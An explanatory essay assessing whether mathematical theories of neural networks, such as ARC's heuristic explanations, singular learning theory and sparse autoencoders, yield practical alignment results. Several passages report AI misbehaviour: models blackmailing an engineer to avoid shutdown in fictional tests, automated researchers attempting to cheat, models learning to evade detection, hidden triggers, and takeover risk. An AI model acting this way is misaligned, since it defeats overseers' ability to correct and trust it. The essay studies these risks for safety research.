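The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use them to train a network. ARC's researchers tried this by training a small network to imitate a random one, a process they call mechanistic distillation. The random "teacher" had 16 neurons per layer and the "student" had 8, and each had 4 hidden layers. The estimator treated the two as a single network that receives every input twice. It estimated the means, variances and covariance of their outputs, A and B, which give the average squared difference:

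E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B),

where E stands for an average over the inputs. At each of 256 steps, the researchers adjusted the student to lower this estimate. For comparison, they trained another student in the ordinary way, on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about as many operations per step.

The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The researchers suggest two reasons. Their guarantees cover random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. The estimator's errors may also push the student in the same direction at every step, whereas errors from random batches tend to cancel out. The experiment shows that training on such estimates is possible, but it doesn't show that doing so is worthwhile, because these networks were far narrower than those on which the estimator does best.

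Training can create patterns that the low-order cumulants miss. Suppose three neurons each output 1 or −1 with equal probability, the first two are independent, and the third always equals their product. Then every pair is independent, so all the covariances are zero. An estimator that tracked only means and covariances would estimate a 1/8 probability that all three output 1. The true probability is 1/4, because the third neuron must output 1 whenever the first two do.

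Such an arrangement is very unlikely to arise by chance in a wide random network, but training will produce it if it lowers the loss. The estimator could detect this arrangement by tracking third-order cumulants, but others might involve four or more neurons. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 175 million groups of four, and an explanation would have to identify the few that matter.

ARC has made some progress on networks that are partly random and partly trained. *Competing with sampling* considers networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and gradient descent trains only the second. Cumulant propagation might fail even for these networks, so ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial and puts tables of the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the tables fit within the permitted length,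 and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them while the network trains.

The estimator must then add up an infinite series of combinations of these tables. Brute force is fast enough when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For smaller but still large layers, ARC was still looking for an efficient method in 2025, and it had not yet tested the approach in practice.

ARC's plan for networks in which every layer is trained draws on the mathematical distinction between structure and randomness. The estimator would treat the weights as a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss, plus a random part. It could handle the random part much as it does now. The explanation would have to supply the structured part, and an algorithm would have to update the explanation after every training step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, in which random networks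 are the base case and the update is the much harder inductive step.

One version of the plan is to find a structured probability distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly be a random draw. This distribution would be a compressed description of the weights. ARC doubts that this simple version would work, because a network could begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The estimator might then need a compressed description of the scrambled weights instead.

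### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

To see how hard it is to explain fully trained networks, ARC's researchers trained some of the smallest networks that do anything interesting and released them in January 2026 as *AlgZoo*. These networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on those that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. An explanation is successful if it leads to an estimate of the network's accuracy at least as good as the one sampling gives with the same amount of compute.

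| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Network's accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far cheaper |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

The smallest network's task is to identify the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive, and their values depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four of the regions, the relative sizes of a₀ and a₁ guarantee the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can give a wrong answer only when x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal. A short calculation gives an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

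This explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about as many bits of selection to find these weights, and therefore regards the network as fully understood. But the method checks the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

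The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, and ARC's researchers worked out roughly what five of them do. One holds the largest number before the latest number, and others help calculate the maximum of the list with one number left out. These maxima are useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then becomes the second-largest number. Using the same idea, the researchers built a network by hand that is 99% accurate, better than the trained one.

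They still could not explain the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and errors in the approximate descriptions matter more as the descriptions get more complicated. But sampling is very easy here, since ten thousand random lists would measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has published the network as an open challenge and says matching sampling on it would be a major breakthrough.

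Compact proofs test explanations more strictly. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers turn an explanation into a program that examines the weights and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation should give a higher guaranteed accuracy or a shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal, Chan and their coauthors used this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) to obtain their lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that found the largest number in a list.

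Gross and his coauthors could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about one of the transformer's circuits, and the proofs revealed nothing new about how the networks work. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a follow-up on networks with one hidden layer that learned group operations, a generalisation of modular addition. It found new structure in these networks and verified that its explanation applies to a large fraction of them. Unlike sampling, these proofs offer certainty, but they were not meant to estimate accuracy with less computation.

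### Rare outputs of small language models

The most realistic test came before ARC turned to random networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random text of a particular kind, such as Spanish words or hexadecimal digits, and tested methods for estimating how often it would rank a given text fragment as the most likely continuation. They picked fragments whose probabilities, measured with about 4 billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was allowed only about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these fragments to appear even once in plain sampling.

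The method closest to ARC's theory, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), relies on a presumption of independence:

1. Run the model on random inputs and record its activations just before the final step.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs.
3. Treat the two parts as independent, and combine the first part from each input with the second part from every input. This turns 65,000 samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones.
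4. Calculate what fraction of the artificial samples would produce the chosen fragment.

Wu and Hilton compared QLD with two kinds of importance sampling, which makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If a certain word often triggers the output, for example, the method might make that word 10,000 times as frequent in the inputs and give each resulting occurrence of the output a weight of 1/10,000. One of the two versions adapts an algorithm that others had developed to find prompts that break a chatbot's safety training.

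QLD beat plain sampling, but on average both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD.

Wu and Hilton argue that importance sampling must fail in some cases, because it has to find inputs that produce the output whose probability it is estimating. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly work out the input. Sampling can't feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, but it is easy to estimate the code's probability by treating the codes as random. A model with a hidden trigger could present a similar problem if the trigger were too hard to find. This is a good reason to keep looking for other methods, but none of the models in the experiment was built this way.

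The ranking also depends on how the estimates are scored. Importance sampling often returned zero, which would have received an infinite penalty under Wu and Hilton's score, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with a score that needs no such adjustment, and added a method of their own. It breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, much as a probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. The method gradually moves simulated activations towards those that would produce the fragment.

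Without the adjustment, importance sampling's frequent zeros worsen its score. QLD avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest fragments. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better. A safety team might well prefer the second score, since underestimating a danger is usually worse than a false alarm. But QLD does well on it because it tends to overestimate, not because it describes the model more accurately.

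Neither QLD nor Parulekar and Liu's method is a full test of heuristic explanations. Both run the model to collect activations and analyze the weights only for the final step, so they don't explain how the earlier layers produced those activations. The task was also much simpler than real use, because the researchers drew each input token independently and looked at only one output token.

### The odds on finding explanations

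ARC seems to have published no competitive estimate for a larger trained network since these experiments. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the organisation in 2026, points out in *Returning to ARC* that we can learn how often GPT-5.6 solves simple, randomly generated mathematics problems only by running it and counting.

He describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. The results so far fit his greater confidence in the first bet. ARC's researchers explained the 10-parameter network by hand, but they have no automatic way to find explanations, and their efforts on the 432-parameter network fell short.

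Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

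## Do methods derived from theory beat methods built without it?

Random sampling is a convenient baseline for ARC's estimators because anyone can run it, and enough samples will establish the right answer. Most other theory-derived tools have no such obvious baseline. A fair comparison requires the same task and the same amount of compute for both methods, a baseline tuned as carefully as the new method, and a right answer obtained independently of both.

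This last condition is the hardest to meet in interpretability. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and cites experiments in which features from models with random weights sometimes scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. Such a score can't show that a tool has found something the model learned. Human labels, retrained networks and direct interventions are better tests.

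### Learning coefficient or plain curvature?

Many results for the local learning coefficient (LLC) don't show whether Fisher information, the ordinary curvature of a model's predictions, would have worked as well. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) compares the two in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints from its training. The paper measures all 144 of the model's components: 128 attention heads and 16 blocks of ordinary neurons.

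The model's task was to predict closing brackets in strings such as "( [ ] )". Using interventions alone, Ji and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 components that keeps track of which brackets are open. Removing the directions that carry this record reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60%. The circuit therefore provided a standard of comparison that did not depend on either measure.

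Close to the trained weights, the loss rises almost exactly like a parabola in every direction, and the LLC estimate becomes

q = ½ · Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ),

where μᵢ is the curvature in direction i and s is a setting that the researcher chooses. Suppose a component has two directions, with curvatures of 100 and 1. If s is 0.001, they contribute about 0.045 and 0.0005, roughly in proportion to their curvature. If s is 1,000, each contributes about 0.5. A low setting thus adds up the curvature, while a high one counts the directions that the data constrain.

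At a fairly low setting, where the sampling passed its checks, the LLC estimate ranked the 144 components almost exactly as total Fisher information did (rank correlation 0.997, where 1 means the same order). The LLC ranking agreed moderately (0.64) with how much removing each component changed the predictions. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, that agreement fell to 0.16.

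Ji and colleagues then asked whether a component's total Fisher information changes at the same points in training as its causal effect. They compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, but it was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own causal effect with the median effect across the model. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend shared across the whole model, which would not help a researcher find the components of a new circuit.

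The theory added little beyond curvature here. The part of the loss that rises as a fourth power made up about 0.03% of the estimate. Counting constrained directions, an idea from the theory, worked better. Changes in the count correlated at 0.40 with changes in a component's own effect and at only 0.13 with the model-wide trend. For the 26 circuit components, however, the correlation was just 0.09, because their effects grew along directions that the data already constrained. The count needs only the curvatures, so a researcher can calculate it without sampling.

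The best measure was simpler than the others. Ji and colleagues scaled a component's output slightly up or down and measured how sharply the predictions changed. This sensitivity had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of removing the component, and once they controlled for it, total Fisher information added almost nothing. Scaling an output down slightly is a small version of removing it, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

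The standard way of sampling the LLC had a more basic problem. Its random walk is supposed to stay near the trained weights, but under standard settings it typically moved each weight by about three times its normal size or more. No walk ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. At the smaller step size, at least 21 of 24 estimates were negative, because the walk had in effect trained the model on brackets and lowered its loss. Keeping the walk in the region would take a pull about 7,000 times as strong as the standard one, and the loss would then hardly affect the walk. This was a severe test, since Pythia-1B learned from general text and had never reached a minimum of the bracket loss. But the result means that LLC estimates for parts of large models need a check on how far the walk has moved.

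Walks that strayed too far to measure the local geometry that the theory describes still gave estimates with some information about training. During training, Pythia-1B learns to represent how far back the last unmatched opening bracket is. In an earlier sweep with different settings, the walks' estimates followed this development with a median correlation of 0.60 after the researchers removed the time trend, compared with 0.04 at best for Fisher information. Part of this correlation came from changes in the size of the weights. The correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.05, so the estimates could not date the change precisely.

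### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Suppose a chatbot gives a strange answer and its developers want to know which training examples are responsible. An influence function estimates how the loss on that answer would change if one example counted slightly more in training. For a model with a single parameter, the classical formula is

influence = −(slope of the answer's loss × slope of the example's loss) / curvature of the training loss.

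The formula fails when the curvature is zero, as it is in many directions in a neural network. EK-FAC, the leading practical version, approximates the curvature one layer at a time and adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the covariance of the two losses, which requires no such division and is estimated with the same kind of random walk as a susceptibility. In a regular model with enough data, this new formula reduces to the classical one.

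Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image classifier 100 times on random subsets of its data and compared the actual losses with those each method predicted. They repeated the experiment five times. The Bayesian method was slightly better than EK-FAC on smaller datasets and slightly worse on larger ones, though the difference on larger ones was within the margin of error. EK-FAC was about five times faster. Both methods beat two simpler ones.

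The Bayesian method did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of a Wikipedia dataset and scored each method's predictions by rank correlation. EK-FAC scored 0.221 and the Bayesian method 0.110. Even gradient similarity, which only checks whether two examples would push the weights in the same direction, scored 0.198. The scores varied widely. The Bayesian result was the best from a broad search over settings, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain the gap. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close it.

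The Bayesian method's main advantage is its speed on large models. On the largest Pythia models tested, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at comparing 400 training sequences with 18 queries. Most of EK-FAC's running time goes into approximating the curvature, and that approximation can be reused, so the advantage would shrink with many more queries. The Bayesian method can also compare individual text fragments efficiently, and it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". But retraining models of this size to check the results would have taken too much compute, so nobody knows whether the Bayesian method was as accurate as EK-FAC. Developers who need only a few queries might reasonably try it first and check the results another way.

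### Sparse autoencoders against simple tools

Superposition is the usual justification for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate overlapping features. However, as Barez and colleagues point out, the method builds on decades of work on sparse coding. Its track record therefore tests the practical value of the superposition hypothesis, but provides little evidence about the bounds and constructions of Hänni, Adler and others.

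*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards it, using two Gemma models and 500 concepts for each of four layers. One baseline, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on other texts from the average on texts about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The resulting direction detects the concept, and adding it to the activations steers the model.

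| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | Not applicable |

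The baselines had 144 labelled examples of each concept, whereas the ordinary autoencoder relied on automatic descriptions of its features. Many of these descriptions were poor, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the autoencoder's low score. Using the labelled examples to choose the feature closed most of the gap in detection but didn't improve steering. Even in detection, the result was barely better than counting words, which doesn't involve looking inside the model.

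Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested autoencoders under conditions more likely to reveal their strengths. A dictionary of meaningful features should help a classifier most when labels are few or wrong, because it makes the classifier less likely to fit accidental patterns. They collected 113 classification tasks and tuned five standard methods on each. They then added classifiers built on autoencoder features, used validation data to choose the best method for each task, and measured the chosen method's performance on new data. This avoids the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

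With plenty of data, the procedure chose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it chose one for up to 40 tasks, but average performance still did not improve. Autoencoder classifiers also did no better than ordinary ones when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. Autoencoders revealed mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in the data, but simple methods gave similar results. Because the baselines were good and the tasks were varied, this is strong evidence against using autoencoders as classifiers when labels exist.

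Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the steering result. They matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. For several topics, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had for Wu and colleagues, but still not as well as prompting. The comparison favors the autoencoders because the new concepts were selected to fit their features. These concepts were probably also easier, since prompting did better on them than on the earlier ones, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on them. They do show that bad labels had made the features seem less effective for steering than they are.

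By late 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute much of it to differences in tasks, baselines and access to labels. On one benchmark for controlling a model's output language, difference-in-means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on autoencoder features. But the two versions used different layers, so the features may not explain the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues still consider autoencoders useful for open-ended exploration, when nobody yet knows what to label.

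A linear probe is the wrong baseline for exploration, because it can only detect something a researcher has already named. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares an autoencoder with a linear probe and with principal component analysis, a standard method that needs no labels, in a network that processes signals from a neutrino detector. The linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with a score of 0.925, on the same scale as the detection scores above, while no single autoencoder feature passed the tests for that task. But the autoencoder separated clean from auxiliary activity without labels, whereas principal component analysis merged the two into one direction. More comparisons with methods that need no labels would help settle what autoencoders are good for.

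### A shape that theory predicted first

A theory can also help researchers decide what to look for. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics and information theory, describes the best possible predictor of a sequence whose source has hidden states. Such a predictor has to track its belief, which is the set of probabilities of the hidden states given what it has seen. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for some sources the possible beliefs form a fractal.

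Adam Shai and colleagues predicted that transformers trained only to guess the next symbol would contain this shape. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), they trained a small transformer on such a source, fitted a linear map from its activations to the beliefs, and found the fractal. They had calculated the fractal from the source alone, so the experiment could have refuted their prediction.

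This example is weaker evidence than it first seems, because a plot of the network's outputs would have shown the fractal too. The source had three symbols as well as three states, and the probabilities of the next symbol were a stretched copy of the beliefs. Shai and colleagues' second source is more convincing. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The second bit is random whatever the first bit was, so the first bit shouldn't change the network's prediction of the second, but it should change the network's beliefs because it affects the third. They found the predicted arrangement of beliefs in this network as well, spread over several layers.

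Without the theory, a researcher could easily have guessed that the network stores the previous bit, and a linear probe would have confirmed it. The full arrangement would have been harder to recognise, because it also includes belief states from before the input has revealed the position in the three-bit cycle. A sparse autoencoder might well have split a continuous triangle into separate features.

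Researchers without such a theory sometimes find strange structure too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. An open-ended search might therefore have found the fractal eventually, but researchers would probably then have had to work out what it was, whereas the theory let them recognise the shape at once.

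Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) later made the predictions more detailed in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* by accounting for how attention combines information from earlier positions. They derived the attention patterns and intermediate shapes that small transformers should learn, and the trained networks matched them. All these predictions depend on knowing the source of the data exactly. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers cannot yet use the method to work out what shape to look for in a chatbot.

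### Scores on the four tests

The table applies the four tests of empirical yield to the five main programs and, for comparison, to computational mechanics. The row for computation in superposition leaves out sparse autoencoders because their design draws little on that mathematics. "Toy" means a small network or a task that researchers built for the purpose.

| Program | Prediction | Discovery | Baseline | Use |
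|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Pass, toy: pentagon-to-hexagon switch | Pass: multigram circuit | Mixed: level with EK-FAC on images, behind on text | None known |
| Computation in superposition | Partial, toy: limit on active features | Partial: attention mechanism spread over several heads | Mixed: neuron splitting won, VPD lost on larger models | None known |
| Natural latents | Untested in trained networks | None | No contest | None known |
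| Causal incentive analysis | Pass, toy: MONA prevents multi-step hacking | None | Pass, toy: MONA against ordinary training | None known |
| Heuristic explanations | Pass: error falls with width in random networks | None | Pass on random networks, rarely on trained ones | None known |
| Computational mechanics | Pass, toy: belief geometry | Pass, toy: belief geometry | No contest | None known |

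## Does the record support theory as a guide or as a prerequisite?

None of the programs in the table has reportedly changed how a company trains or checks a deployed model. A sceptic may conclude that alignment can do without them, while someone who thinks theory is a prerequisite may conclude from the same record that alignment is in trouble. They disagree mainly about how much people can learn about far more capable models from experiments on today's.

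### Confidence before superintelligence

Researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute formed Resolution in 2026. Its launch announcement contains a careful argument for theory, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems far more capable than people may arrive within a few years.
2. Developers can observe a system in situations they control, such as training and tests. They also need it to behave well where they have little control, such as on long tasks carried out at large scale in the world.
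3. Good behaviour in controlled situations is not enough to justify confidence about the others.
4. Confidence therefore requires principled reasons to expect good behaviour to carry over, and experiments at AI companies are unlikely to supply them before superintelligence arrives.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano supports the third premise. Developers penalise bad behaviour when they catch it, so a system may learn to behave well or merely to avoid getting caught. Developers can't tell these apart in situations where they would catch bad behaviour. An AI with ambitious goals of its own might do even better in tests, because it would want developers to deploy it widely.

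The fourth premise is weaker. Resolution hopes for a better science of deep learning and for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training procedure's risk of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove them under assumptions that real training may not strictly satisfy. Researchers would then have to find out how much the violations matter, which they could do only in situations they control. This would still be progress if the assumptions were easier to check than the absence of a hidden motive, but researchers would still have to extrapolate beyond those situations.

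Even if developers need theory to be confident that a superintelligence will be aligned, they might build an aligned one without it. Resolution's argument is a good reason not to take that chance, but it doesn't show that alignment is impossible without theory.

In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen makes the stronger claim that fundamental changes in how we understand minds are necessary before anyone can build a superintelligence that does not cause human extinction. His reason is that AI developers, unlike most engineers, can't reason precisely about situations they have never seen. This shows only that such reasoning is valuable, not that every attempt without it must fail. Gillen concedes that his team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. If he is right that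 theory is necessary and that it may come too late, the immediate task is to gain time.

Resolution thinks theory non-profits have failed to affect frontier training partly because small groups can't easily do the engineering. It also thinks that the theories have to be combined. Singular learning theory, for example, might show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for, which would have to come from scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily judge). This is a significant concession from an organisation that Murfet helped to found. The non-profits' failure could equally mean that the theories aren't useful yet, and it is hard to tell these explanations apart while every group is small.

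A large grant may help settle the matter. Resolution announced $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, with a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant reflects the funder's judgment of people and plans, and is not evidence that the research works. But if Resolution spends the money and still has no effect on frontier training, lack of resources will be a much less convincing explanation. The outcome may not be simple to judge, because Resolution also intends to look for obstacles that show why alignment is hard, and finding one would count as a result.

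### Theory as insurance

Theory may be worth pursuing even if it probably won't be needed. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, in the sense that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

Christiano puts ARC's chance of success at about 10%. If that were independent of such a breakdown, both would happen about 2.5% of the time (10% of 25%). His own estimate of the benefit is smaller. For example, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. A smaller figure makes sense because others might find a solution anyway and ARC's success would not remove all the risk. He still considers this an exceptional return for one organisation.

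Theory is most valuable as insurance if it can work when existing methods fail. Christiano argues that those methods could fail together. If very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details, then adjusting those details won't shape their behaviour. Monitoring will fail once people can't recognise a malicious plan even when another AI points it out. Better detection would reveal the problem without solving it. ARC plans to estimate what a model would do in situations that nobody can stage, and to train against that estimate. Christiano expects a crisis to leave months or years, not decades, to find a new method, so he wants the work to begin now.

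He also gives one of the best objections. He thinks it fairly likely that an AI will take over because developers apply existing methods badly, even though those methods could have worked in principle. In that case, another researcher might do more good by improving ordinary training and monitoring than by joining ARC.

A different objection, from a commenter, is that no explanation of a network's computation can determine which differences matter to people. The weights don't settle whether an answer was tactful or manipulative, for example. Christiano made a relevant suggestion when asked how an explanation could reveal that a chess program isn't trying to win. He says developers could use ARC's estimator to gauge how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated. The estimate should jump when a model begins trying to take over, although the estimator has no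 concept of "trying". People would still have to judge what counts as wrong, so this answers the objection only where their judgement is reliable. Christiano acknowledges that it fails if the takeover would fool the investigators too.

These probabilities are the judgements of the organisation's own head, and there is little data to check them against. His expectation that a failure may show within 6 to 12 months is more useful. He also says explaining ARC's tiny AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone, so outsiders have a definite result to watch for.

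### Engines before thermodynamics

Supporters of theory as a guide make the more modest claim that it helps researchers discard false leads and choose what to measure. Hoogland argues by analogy with the steam engine. Classical mechanics could describe an engine's work but not its heat. Thermodynamics introduced free energy, which accounts for both measurable energy and the energy hidden in the motion of particles. Hoogland thinks deep learning needs a similar correction. The training loss alone doesn't determine which solution a network learns, so he recommends also measuring the solution's complexity.

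Steam engines came before this theory, so they are a poor example of theory as a prerequisite, but theory can still be a guide if it improves later work. Practice also guided theory, because engineers already knew that higher temperatures and pressures made engines more efficient, and this gave theorists a definite regularity to explain. Deep learning has comparable regularities in its scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. However, Hoogland points out that these laws are much worse at predicting particular abilities.

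The analogy is less encouraging about time and instruments. Thermodynamics took decades to develop, which is longer than Resolution expects to have. Engineers could read a pressure gauge with some confidence, but the standard method for estimating the local learning coefficient failed its checks on a billion-parameter model.

The consequences of failure also differ. Parliament was able to investigate the Norwich explosion, but an AI takeover might leave nobody able to respond. Understanding neural networks early is therefore more valuable, though no more likely to happen in time.

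Resolution predicts that theory and experiment will catch different false leads. For example, the impossibility theorem of Friedl, Ward and colleagues shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, so researchers don't need to test such training strategies one by one in search of a guarantee.

A theory used to filter research ideas can also reject good ones. Hoogland recalls that classical learning theory implied larger networks would fit accidental patterns and do badly on new data. Anyone who had used that theory to choose research projects would have avoided the very large networks behind today's AI. Singular learning theory is consistent with such networks generalising, but it became influential in deep learning only after experiments had shown that they do. Theorists therefore need to show that a new theory would filter ideas better than classical theory did.

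The best support for theory as a guide comes from the multigram circuit and the fractal of beliefs, where theory suggested what to measure or what shape to look for. Both cases involved small networks, and nobody has measured how much longer the same discoveries would have taken without theory.

A less ambitious kind of theory may be easier to use. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a model's traits more common, and tests it on several training setups. The paper starts from a question developers already have, which is why training sometimes makes a bad trait spread, so its results should be easier to apply than those of a theory that began in algebraic geometry. However, the framework is too new to have much of a record.

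### Progress without the theories

The sceptical case is that developers have improved alignment training without any of the five programs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied cases where Anthropic's Claude models acted harmfully in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests of this kind.

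| Additional training data | Amount (millions of text fragments) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| An AI declines and explains its values | 85 | About 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the best data modelled on the tests, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on it also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues did good scientific work here without needing theorems. They hypothesized that Claude fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI when its safety training didn't cover a situation. When they tested this by changing the AI's name in one dilemma, the model misbehaved more if the AI wasn't called Claude.

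AI systems can now do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents proposed and tested training methods for ten kinds of failure and reduced all ten. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the researchers could not. The agents mostly refined techniques from the existing literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique.

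Lindsey (2026), however, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He works at Anthropic, as do several of the researchers who reported the successes. His observations are compatible with the successes, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. They warn that such training can hide a problem without fixing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and regard these as the easier case for automation.

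The sceptics are therefore right that alignment can improve without the five theories, but this does not show that the improvement will continue up to superintelligence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

Poor generalisation doesn't automatically strengthen the case for mathematical theory either. Lindsey's team has moved away from its long-term attempt to understand networks completely, and towards work that should help safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, describes a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Both teams still look inside models, but they now choose problems closer to immediate use. Lindsey's reasons include recent misbehaviour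 by AI systems and models that write out less of their thinking. These reasons make the work more urgent, but they don't show that a complete understanding is impossible.

### When proofs become cheap

Language models have made theorems much easier to prove and check. Two researchers needed about 20 hours to find the flaw in the first proof of the conjecture about natural latents, whereas a computer could check every line of the proof that Lorell later obtained with language models. Resolution cites a more famous result, AI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

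AI has made both proofs and experiments easier to produce, so easier proofs alone are not a reason to favor theory over experiment. Theory's advantage is that a computer can check a formal proof completely, whereas a method can score well in an experiment for a bad reason. Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from its automated researchers. When no benchmark can reveal such errors, a proof means that people don't have to take at least one part of the work on trust.

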